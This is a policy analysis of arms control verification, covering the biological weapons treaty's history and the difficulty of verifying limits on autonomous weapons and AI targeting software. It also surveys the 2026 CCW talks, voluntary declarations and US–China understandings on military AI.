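BWC members asked a group of experts to study verification, and after it reported in 1993 they began to negotiate a protocol with declarations and visits. Progress was slow, and in a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the word "verification" in the protocol's name was still in square brackets, which mark disputed text. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that inspections would miss violations while exposing its biological defences and its companies' secrets.

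The American objection was only partly technical. Two months later *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet for defensive research. Inspectors might have struggled to tell whether such work was legal. But drug companies had also lobbied hard against inspections, and other governments had reservations about the draft.

Formal discussion of verification resumed only after 2022, when BWC members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* calls this the first such discussion in 20 years. CBW Events (2024), which publishes daily reports on the meetings, notes that members had not studied the science of verification since 1993.

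In a UN speech in September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly promised to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) notes. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged governments to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening it created.

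The working group failed to adopt its final report that December. By August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, but none of it would bind them unless they accepted the whole text by consensus. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, and in recent sessions Iran and Russia had objected to the direction of the talks. Delegates also disagreed about whether exporting countries could refuse to sell biological equipment.

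The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Even with an agreement, the BWC would still have no inspectors. The draft would set up an open-ended group to discuss verification, and a conference in 2027 would decide what to do next.

### Does the difference come from how widely each technology is used?

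Vaynman and Volpe's framework fits the isolated nuclear industry well but has more trouble explaining why chemicals and biology turned out so differently. Vaynman and Volpe give the two technologies the same scores for recent decades, rating both as hard to tell from their civilian forms, with few uses as weapons and many in the civilian economy. Yet they expect inspections to be possible for chemicals and nearly impossible for biology. They separate the cases by whether military or commercial worries mattered more in the negotiations, which an observer could hardly know beforehand.

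Their explanation for the commercial difference is plausible for 2001. Biotechnology companies had far more new discoveries to protect than chemical companies, and regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs by 2000. But it can't explain the lack of inspectors in 1972, when states signed the BWC, because there was hardly a biotechnology industry to protect. Scientists developed the basic method of genetic engineering only in 1973, and regulators approved the first drug made with it in 1982.

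### Does it come from political will?

Political decisions explain the timing better than ease of monitoring does. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory chemical inspections in 1987, the year it also accepted inspectors at its missile plants. Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on inspections in general, while chemical production had not become easier to monitor. Similarly, the biological protocol collapsed in 2001 after a new American administration reviewed it.

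But political will is an unreliable explanation if the only evidence for it is that a treaty succeeded. What leaders want also matters. Nixon's determination to get rid of biological weapons made him less concerned about verification, because he thought the weapons were hardly worth cheating for. Trump publicly promised verification in 2025, but less than a year later his diplomats were questioning whether any verification measures should be legally binding.

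If the United States had accepted the 2001 protocol, inspectors would have visited some laboratories. They might have deterred cheating by spotting equipment that didn't fit a laboratory's declared work, such as an aerosol chamber in a vaccine plant. But they would have had much less to measure than nuclear or chemical inspectors do.

| | What states report | What inspectors check | What they can easily miss |
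|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Stocks and movements of uranium and plutonium | Whether material is missing and, under the Additional Protocol, whether there are undeclared activities | Secret plants |
| Chemical | Weapons stockpiles and plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts | Destruction of weapons, and whether plants match their declarations | Small batches and undeclared stocks |
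| Biological | Laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, in annual reports that many members don't submit | Nothing, because there are no inspectors | Almost any secret programme |

Counting material works for plutonium because a stolen kilogram cannot grow, and producing more requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It also works fairly well for chemical weapons, because an army needs tonnes of them. It works less well for bacteria because they multiply. With unlimited food and space, one gram of bacteria that doubled every half hour would become a tonne in about ten hours. Growth in real fermenters is slower, but a government could still destroy its stock before an inspection and grow a new one from a small sample afterwards. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, and laboratories need them to develop vaccines.

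Vaynman and Volpe's scores do not show this difference, because they rate all three technologies as hard to distinguish. The difference is probably an important reason why biological inspections are less promising than chemical ones, even when governments want them. A paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) acknowledged that the experts who reported in 1993 had not settled which agents to check or in what quantities. Delegates put agents and quantities on the agenda of the proposed verification group, according to an automatic United Nations transcript from August 2026.

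## Could anyone verify limits on autonomous weapons?

An army could change an autonomous weapon's software after an inspection even more easily than it could regrow a stock of bacteria, because the change takes minutes and needs no laboratory.

### Two identical drones

Imagine two small armed drones from the same production line. Each has a camera, a radio, a small computer and an explosive charge, and each can recognise a military vehicle and steer into it. Drone A sends its operator a picture and attacks only if the operator approves. Drone B attacks as soon as its software identifies a target with high confidence. Suppose a treaty allows A and bans B.

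| What an inspector examines | What it can show | What it leaves open | What a later software update changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Size, range, payload and sensors | Whether anyone has to approve an attack | Nothing |
| Software | Whether the program waits for approval | Whether other drones run the same program | Everything the inspector found |
| Communications link | Whether an operator could have been in contact | Whether the operator approved the attack | The drone can keep its radio but stop waiting for an answer |
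| Records of an attack | Whether the system logged an approval, and when | Whether a person gave it after real thought | New software could log false approvals |

A drone's communications link is limited evidence of whether a human chose its target. A drone that attacks while jamming blocks every signal can't be getting its operator's approval at that moment, but the operator may have picked the target a minute earlier. A working link proves even less, because an autonomous drone could use its radio just to send back video.

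Inspectors could read a drone's software to check whether it waits for human approval, though the result would hold only for that drone on that day. They would find the step where the program waits, then compare hashes to confirm that the copy on the drone matched the copy they had read. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Inspectors could also check a random sample of drones, as they did with missiles under New START. This would probably catch an army that had already put the banned software on many of its drones, but the army could wait to install it until the inspectors had left. A hundred technicians, each taking five minutes per drone, could convert 10,000 drones in just over eight hours.

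Lamberth and Scharre therefore consider inspections a weak option unless states can find a way to address updates made after the inspectors leave. Coe and Vaynman's model supports a similar conclusion. In the earlier starting case, the surplus from a deal was 2 and the gain from arming was 10. If an attempt to arm always succeeded within one period, that gain would have to be about 2.1 or less for a deal to hold without inspectors. Whether such a deal could hold for autonomous weapons therefore depends largely on how much an army gains by removing the human.

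### What armed forces use now

In Ukraine, jamming is the main reason to remove the operator. A person steers most small attack drones there by watching video from the drone's camera, and jamming often cuts the link just before the drone reaches its target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't block, so the operator stays in control. Others carry software that locks on to a target the operator has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. A drone with this software has much of what it would need to become an autonomous weapon, but it isn't one because a person still chooses the target.

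In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The agency listed the drone's components, including a small commercial computer built around a chip from the American company Nvidia. An enemy that recovers wreckage can inspect the weapon without any treaty. The wreckage shows what the drone could do, but usually not whether a person approved a particular attack.

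The Ukrainian drone companies that Livingstone (2026) interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* all said they left the final strike decision to a person, because the risk of hitting civilians was too high. One developer said that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This suggests that full autonomy still offered a fairly modest gain in early 2026. However, the companies had an obvious reason to say they keep people in charge, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

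Livingstone also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on the American targeting system Maven. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures probably understate what newer software can do. The gain from autonomy also depends on the alternative. An autonomous drone that finds 40% of its targets does worse than a drone with a good operator, but better than one that jamming has made useless.

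Some older weapons attack without a person approving each strike. The Phalanx gun on American warships, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched it on. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on their source. A ban on every autonomous weapon would therefore cover systems that armed forces have relied on for decades.

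Drone designs also change quickly. Engineers on both sides of the war in Ukraine often alter radios and software within weeks as the enemy learns to jam them. If a manufacturer issued an update every two weeks, inspectors would have to review 26 versions of a single model each year. Slower change would reduce that work, which partly supports the plateau claim, but drones A and B would still look the same even if their design never changed again.

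### When software only recommends a target

Targeting software raises a different problem, because a person still decides whether to attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early case from October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. The targeting software, Maven, detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim.

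A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to this attack, and outsiders would have struggled to tell that AI was involved. Shabibi writes that armed forces had fielded many such systems years before the public knew about them.

The evidence about the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is still incomplete. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

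The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

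Wan and colleagues treat Maven's role in the strike as more settled than it is. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

Limits on targeting software would be even harder to verify than limits on drones. The software can run on ordinary servers, and it leaves no wreckage for the enemy to examine. An inspector who looked closely enough to understand how it chose targets might also learn which enemy sites an army had found, and how. The inspector's own country could be on the target list, which makes this an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off.

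### What the historical tests suggest

Vaynman and Volpe study drones as two separate cases. They list early drones, which were easy to tell from civilian aircraft, among the technologies that states managed to limit without cooperative monitoring. They rate the drones of 2006 to 2020 as both hard to distinguish from civilian ones and widely used, which puts them in the group with the worst prospects for arms control. Commercial competition had made small drones cheap, and armed forces and businesses had found many uses for them.

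Inspections would also reveal a lot of sensitive information. According to Vaynman and Volpe, what inspectors learned while checking that a civilian factory wasn't making armed drones could help an enemy choose factories to bomb or sabotage. Inspectors might also see power system designs that a commercial rival could copy.

That coding probably makes autonomous weapons look easier to control than they are. It is based on whether an observer can tell a military drone from a civilian one, but verifying a limit on autonomy also requires telling one military drone from another. A large uncrewed bomber is easy to distinguish from a civilian aircraft, and satellites could count such bombers at their bases, but they couldn't show whether a bomber's software requires approval before it attacks. Inspectors at Votkinsk could rely on a 20-centimetre difference between two missiles, whereas drones A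 and B have no physical difference to measure.

### Limits on visible features

To avoid this problem, Lamberth and Scharre suggest ignoring the software and limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those under remote control. The INF Treaty similarly banned the missiles it covered whether they carried nuclear or non-nuclear warheads.

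Under a ban on all small armed drones, finding one would prove a violation, whatever software it ran. But a search that found none would prove little, because an army could hide thousands in ordinary warehouses, or buy civilian drones and attach explosives to them shortly before a war.

The greater difficulty is what states would have to give up. Reagan could do without non-nuclear missiles of the banned ranges, but Ukraine depends on small armed drones that people fly by remote control. Limits on large uncrewed aircraft or warships look more practical, because these take longer to build and are easier to count. Such limits would restrict the size of a force but would not show how autonomous it was.

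### Rules on places and targets

States could instead allow autonomous attacks only against certain targets, such as missiles, radars and warships, or only in places with few civilians. This would leave Phalanx and Harpy legal. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, including clear signals before they use force. The other side could observe a ship's behaviour without knowing how its software worked.

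Such rules make some violations visible. If an autonomous weapon attacks a market when the rules allow it to attack only radars, survivors and wreckage can show what it hit. That evidence may not show whether the army set the wrong target, the software made a mistake or a person approved the attack. Following the rules in peacetime is weak evidence that an army will follow them in wartime, since it can update the software before it attacks.

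Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited bombing "undefended" cities, but its drafters did not foresee that air defences could do little to stop bombers. Another rule required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them. Germany tried to follow it early in the First World War, but surfacing left its submarines vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships.

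### Records of human decisions

Secure records could help investigators establish whether a person had approved an attack. A weapon's control system would record what the operator saw, who approved the strike and when. The army would immediately send a hash of the record to a neutral body. The hash alone wouldn't reveal the details of the strike, but if the army later produced an altered record, its hash would not match the one sent earlier.

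This would prove that nobody had changed the record since the army sent the hash, but not that the record was true to begin with, because a program could enter a false approval. It also would not reveal attacks by weapons the army had never connected to the system.

A genuine approval may also involve very little judgment. If the records show that one operator approved 100 strikes in 50 minutes, a person made every decision but had an average of 30 seconds for each. Such records could help investigators distinguish careful judgment from routine acceptance of the software's recommendations, which inspecting the weapon could not do.

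Investigators would still need permission to see the records. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the Minab school, but more than 120 days later, the government had not formally released its findings. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon opened a second review after the Barisha attack but never released the results.

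A treaty could make refusing to open a record a violation in itself, much as SALT I prohibited hiding a silo whatever was inside it. Governments would probably resist, because the records could reveal how their sensors worked and how quickly they could strike. They might let a few trusted experts examine the records in private, but Iraq's experience with UN inspectors shows how hard it can be to keep spies out.

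### Tests and purchases

Inspectors could also look at how an army develops and buys its weapons. Its contracts may require drones to find targets without an operator, which would be good evidence of intent. An army that wants reliable autonomous drones has to test them, and tests can reveal violations, as they did when the United States detected Russia's banned 9M729 missile.

Missile tests are easier to interpret than tests of autonomous weapons. Observers can measure how far a missile flies, but a drone attacking a dummy tank looks the same whether or not a person approved the attack. Developers can also do much of their testing in simulation, and armies already at war can test new software in combat. Contracts are also hard to interpret. They might be for permitted weapons, because a drone that waits for human approval needs almost all the same abilities as one that attacks without it.

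Inspections of testing would work best for large programmes with formal requirements and specialised test ranges. They would probably miss a small company that sends its software directly to a military unit. They would also expose the weapons' weaknesses. An enemy that read a report on how often a drone fails to recognise a camouflaged tank would learn how to hide its own tanks.

### Restrictions on hardware

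The most direct way to address the problem of software updates is to restrict the hardware. Lamberth and Scharre suggest storing the approved program in read-only memory, which the army can't rewrite, or building it into a specialised chip. An inspector who examined the chip could then be fairly confident that this drone would keep waiting for approval. But the army could replace the circuit board, or add a second computer that sends the approval signal itself. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the electronics and return to check the seals, as nuclear inspectors do, and they couldn't check the seal on a drone that was destroyed in an attack.

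Lamberth and Scharre also discuss devices that monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. These devices would require better technology than existed when they wrote in 2023, and states would have to accept foreign sensors in weapons they might soon use. They could also cause a dangerous false alarm if an army installed a routine software improvement during a crisis and its rival concluded that it was preparing to break the agreement.

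States could also try to restrict the chips, but this is more promising for the training of the largest AI models than for a drone that needs only one small computer. Russia's V2U drone, for example, used a commercial computer that reached it despite Western sanctions. A chip limit strict enough to stop such drones would also affect much civilian equipment, including robots and cameras.

### Can reciprocity replace inspection?

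A common reply is that much of the law of war works without inspections. Nobody checks in advance that an army will treat prisoners decently, but countries may still obey the rules because they expect the enemy to retaliate if they don't. On this view, governments could agree on rules for autonomous weapons without first working out how to verify compliance. Some governments are discussing such rules at the UN.

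The best evidence for this argument is James Morrow's study of violations of the law of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. As Lamberth and Scharre summarise it, Morrow found that reciprocity was key to compliance. Treaties often helped by showing each side what restraint the other expected. But violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

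The bombing of cities in the Second World War shows both effects. At first Germany and Britain tried to attack only military targets, and Hitler avoided ordering attacks on British cities because he feared retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler began the Blitz, and both sides abandoned restraint.

Both governments could see bombs falling on their cities. This kind of reciprocity would not work well for a rule that a person must approve each attack, because the victim usually can't tell whether a person approved it. A state could break the rule without provoking retaliation, or suffer retaliation for an attack that a person had approved. Morrow's findings offer little reassurance here, because a study of violations can include only those that somebody noticed.

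Reciprocity would work better for a rule about results, such as a ban on autonomous attacks against hospitals or civilian ships. Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest that states manage behaviour when they can't verify limits on a technology, although they admit that this means responding only after the damage is done. Outsiders can sometimes judge an attack without access to the attacker's software. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, although the Pentagon had not yet published its own findings.

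Mistakes would strain even these rules. One navigation error helped end restraint in 1940, and an army that uses thousands of autonomous weapons might make many errors in a month. Its enemy would have to decide each time whether to believe the attack was an accident. Secure records would help, because the army could voluntarily open them to support its explanation.

Whether a ban holds also depends on how useful the weapon is. The ban on lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness has held so far without inspectors. It is an encouraging precedent for a rule about software because it depends on the designer's purpose, which, like software, is hard to observe. But armies had little need for blinding lasers. They may have much more to gain from drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radios, especially as the software improves.

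Retaliation also requires an enemy that can strike back effectively. Two armies with similar drones may be able to deter each other, but Barakat and his friends could not deter the United States. Morrow found that democratic institutions can help sustain restraint even after an opponent breaks the rules. For this to protect people who can't retaliate, legislators and courts need to find out what happened. On 13 October 2026 the American congressman Jason Crow asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, when he would release the Minab investigation. EconoTimes reported ten days later that the Pentagon had not announced a date.

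## What have governments agreed on military AI, and which route could go further?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention agreed to spend two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not agree on whether the rules would be legally binding. Governments have also made several voluntary commitments on military AI, and the United States and China have agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

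### Why one country can block the talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The convention contains mostly general rules, and the limits are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can refuse the rest.

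The parties decide by consensus, so one government can stop the other 127 from even starting to negotiate. A government may want to block a new protocol rather than simply refuse to join it, because the protocol could affect it either way. Allies that had joined might not take part in operations that use the banned weapon, and companies might stop making it. Over time, courts might also treat the ban as customary law, which can apply to states that never signed the treaty.

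Supporters of strict rules have a veto too. In 2011 the United States and other owners of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only the older ones. About 50 countries blocked it. Many had already joined a treaty against nearly all cluster munitions, and they feared a weaker rule would make the newer ones look acceptable.

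### How experts agreed on the elements of an instrument

CCW parties first decided to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. An attempt to start treaty negotiations failed at the 2021 review conference. Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from the United States and Russia.

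In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a record published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The experts could write down what a set of rules might contain, as long as they left open whether it would be a treaty.

They adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The agreed elements were:

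- a description of what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon system
- a statement that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons
- a requirement for human judgment and control, to make sure that their use complies with that law
- ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that users can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

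In den Bosch did not mention inspections. France's delegate listed "verification measures", but the transcript was machine-generated from an interpreter's words, so it is unclear what the delegate meant.

To reach agreement, governments dropped some provisions and left other issues unresolved. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made other major changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice. France said that the experts still had to discuss legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The United States also wanted more work on when to review modifications. This gap is serious because a software update can make a drone that waits for approval act without it.

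### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news site, the parties told the expert group to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

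Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a *Guardian* report, quotes the mandate for countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The experts now have a larger task than under the 2023 mandate, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. But because consensus is required, any party can still object to a sentence of the draft or refuse at the end to make it binding.

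A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) campaigned for a binding protocol. According to Bot Mutiny, they wanted to finish negotiating it within one year.

The United States preferred voluntary rules. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and small groups of legal and technical specialists. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the *Guardian* that the Americans had proposed five years, but that in her experience governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

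**Russia** argued that existing law was enough. In September its delegate promised a constructive approach, but said that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with humanitarian law and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. In November, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

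**China** was willing to accept a new protocol, according to the *Guardian*, but this may be a smaller concession than it sounds. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning only weapons that combined several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop once started and being able to teach themselves new abilities. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by agreeing to a ban on those terms.

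**European states** were divided, but exactly how is unclear. Bot Mutiny reports that European states supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law. In September, Switzerland said it wanted a binding instrument, possibly combined with voluntary commitments. France said the new mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards a mandate everyone could accept. Britain asked only for a mandate with broad support. Some of these governments would probably join a binding protocol but were not prepared to break with the United States over it.

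During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The figure overstates how many were ready to sign, because being open to negotiations commits a government to very little. It is also lower than the 130 the coalition had listed in August as supporting binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

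The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the result as an achievement after more than ten years of talks. A Swiss foreign ministry statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, called it "a significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Both reactions are fair. The parties had agreed for the first time to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the result fell short of the legally binding one that Switzerland had said in September was its objective.

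### Voluntary commitments

The United States led the most detailed voluntary commitment, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final text was published in November 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Countries that endorse the declaration say they will review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. The declaration has no way to check whether countries keep these promises.

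The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which also cover uses other than autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, governments met in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya plans to host a fourth in April 2027.

Support from the largest military powers has fallen. The United States endorsed the documents from the first two summits, and China endorsed the first, but neither signed in 2026, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that Israel and Russia also refused to sign. But Just Security reports that the organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, so its missing signature is weak evidence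 of falling support.

Resolutions on military AI have also won broad support at the UN General Assembly without the leading powers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports two votes in late 2025 in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. A general resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. One on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both. The American position seems to have hardened, since the United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

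These resolutions are recommendations, and governments disagree about what should follow them. At UN talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026, proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary information exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The talks reached no consensus on any of them.

### What the United States and China have promised each other

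After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, the White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, Reuters).

The promise covers only the final decision. Software could still detect an apparent attack, assess the warning's reliability and recommend a response to a president who had minutes to decide. The two governments have published no rules for those earlier steps, and the News Times (2026) found in May 2026 that they had added no detail to the promise. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still describes the promise as helpful, because it reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate a launch. That is probably right, although neither country had much reason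 to automate the decision anyway.

Wider talks on AI have been slow to develop. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 in what both sides had described as the first of several meetings. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American export controls, and the series ended after that meeting. China raised AI again when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no further discussions had followed by early May 2026, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026).

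The pace then picked up:

- **May 2026.** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **September 2026.** After a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.
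- **November 2026.** Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent described the November agreement in two ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a thousand drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version but probably violate the first.

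Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. The main evidence for the understanding is therefore Bessent's account.

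CNAS wants American and Chinese specialists to discuss AI in nuclear operations in detail. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would instead limit the AI talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything like an arms control deal. Such an exchange is easier to start, but it would not settle what role software may play in warning of a nuclear attack.

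### Three earlier bans

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Of these three bans, only the one on blinding lasers came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 |
| Route | CCW, by consensus | Separate treaty | Separate treaty |
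| What it bans | Use and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
| Parties in 2026 | About 110 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Main absentees | None of the largest military powers | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six, and Ukraine |
| Recent withdrawals | None | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |
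| Recent use | None confirmed in war | By Russia and Myanmar, among others | By Russia and Ukraine, among others |

**Blinding lasers.** In the early 1990s the US Army was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The United States at first resisted a ban, but it changed its policy shortly before that year's final negotiations and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in the autumn. The resulting protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers and could still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. No army depended on blinding lasers, whereas several already use weapons that can attack without a person approving each strike.

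**Landmines.** In May 1996, CCW parties restricted mines further but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The negotiators could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

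Parties to the landmine treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty's effect on outsiders is harder to measure, but it seems to have influenced American policy, though not determined it. The United States had already stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. In 2014 President Obama brought American policy closer to the treaty by limiting the use of these mines to the Korean peninsula. Trump lifted that limit in 2020 and Biden restored it in 2022, but in 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

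Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five members that border Russia left the treaty so they could use mines to defend themselves. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

**Cluster munitions** scatter small bombs, many of which fail to explode at first and kill civilians later. After CCW parties failed to agree on a ban in 2006, Norway started separate talks in February 2007. Negotiators adopted a treaty 15 months later.

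The cluster munitions ban also affected at least one company in a country that didn't join. The American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, partly because political opposition had made foreign sales difficult. But the United States kept its stockpile and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

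### A treaty without the major military powers

The main advantage of leaving the CCW is that no single government could veto the text. Treaty supporters could then include rules that the experts left out. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Russia and the United States are unlikely to accept. The rules could also come sooner. The separate talks on landmines and cluster munitions each took less than two years, while the CCW talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than ten.

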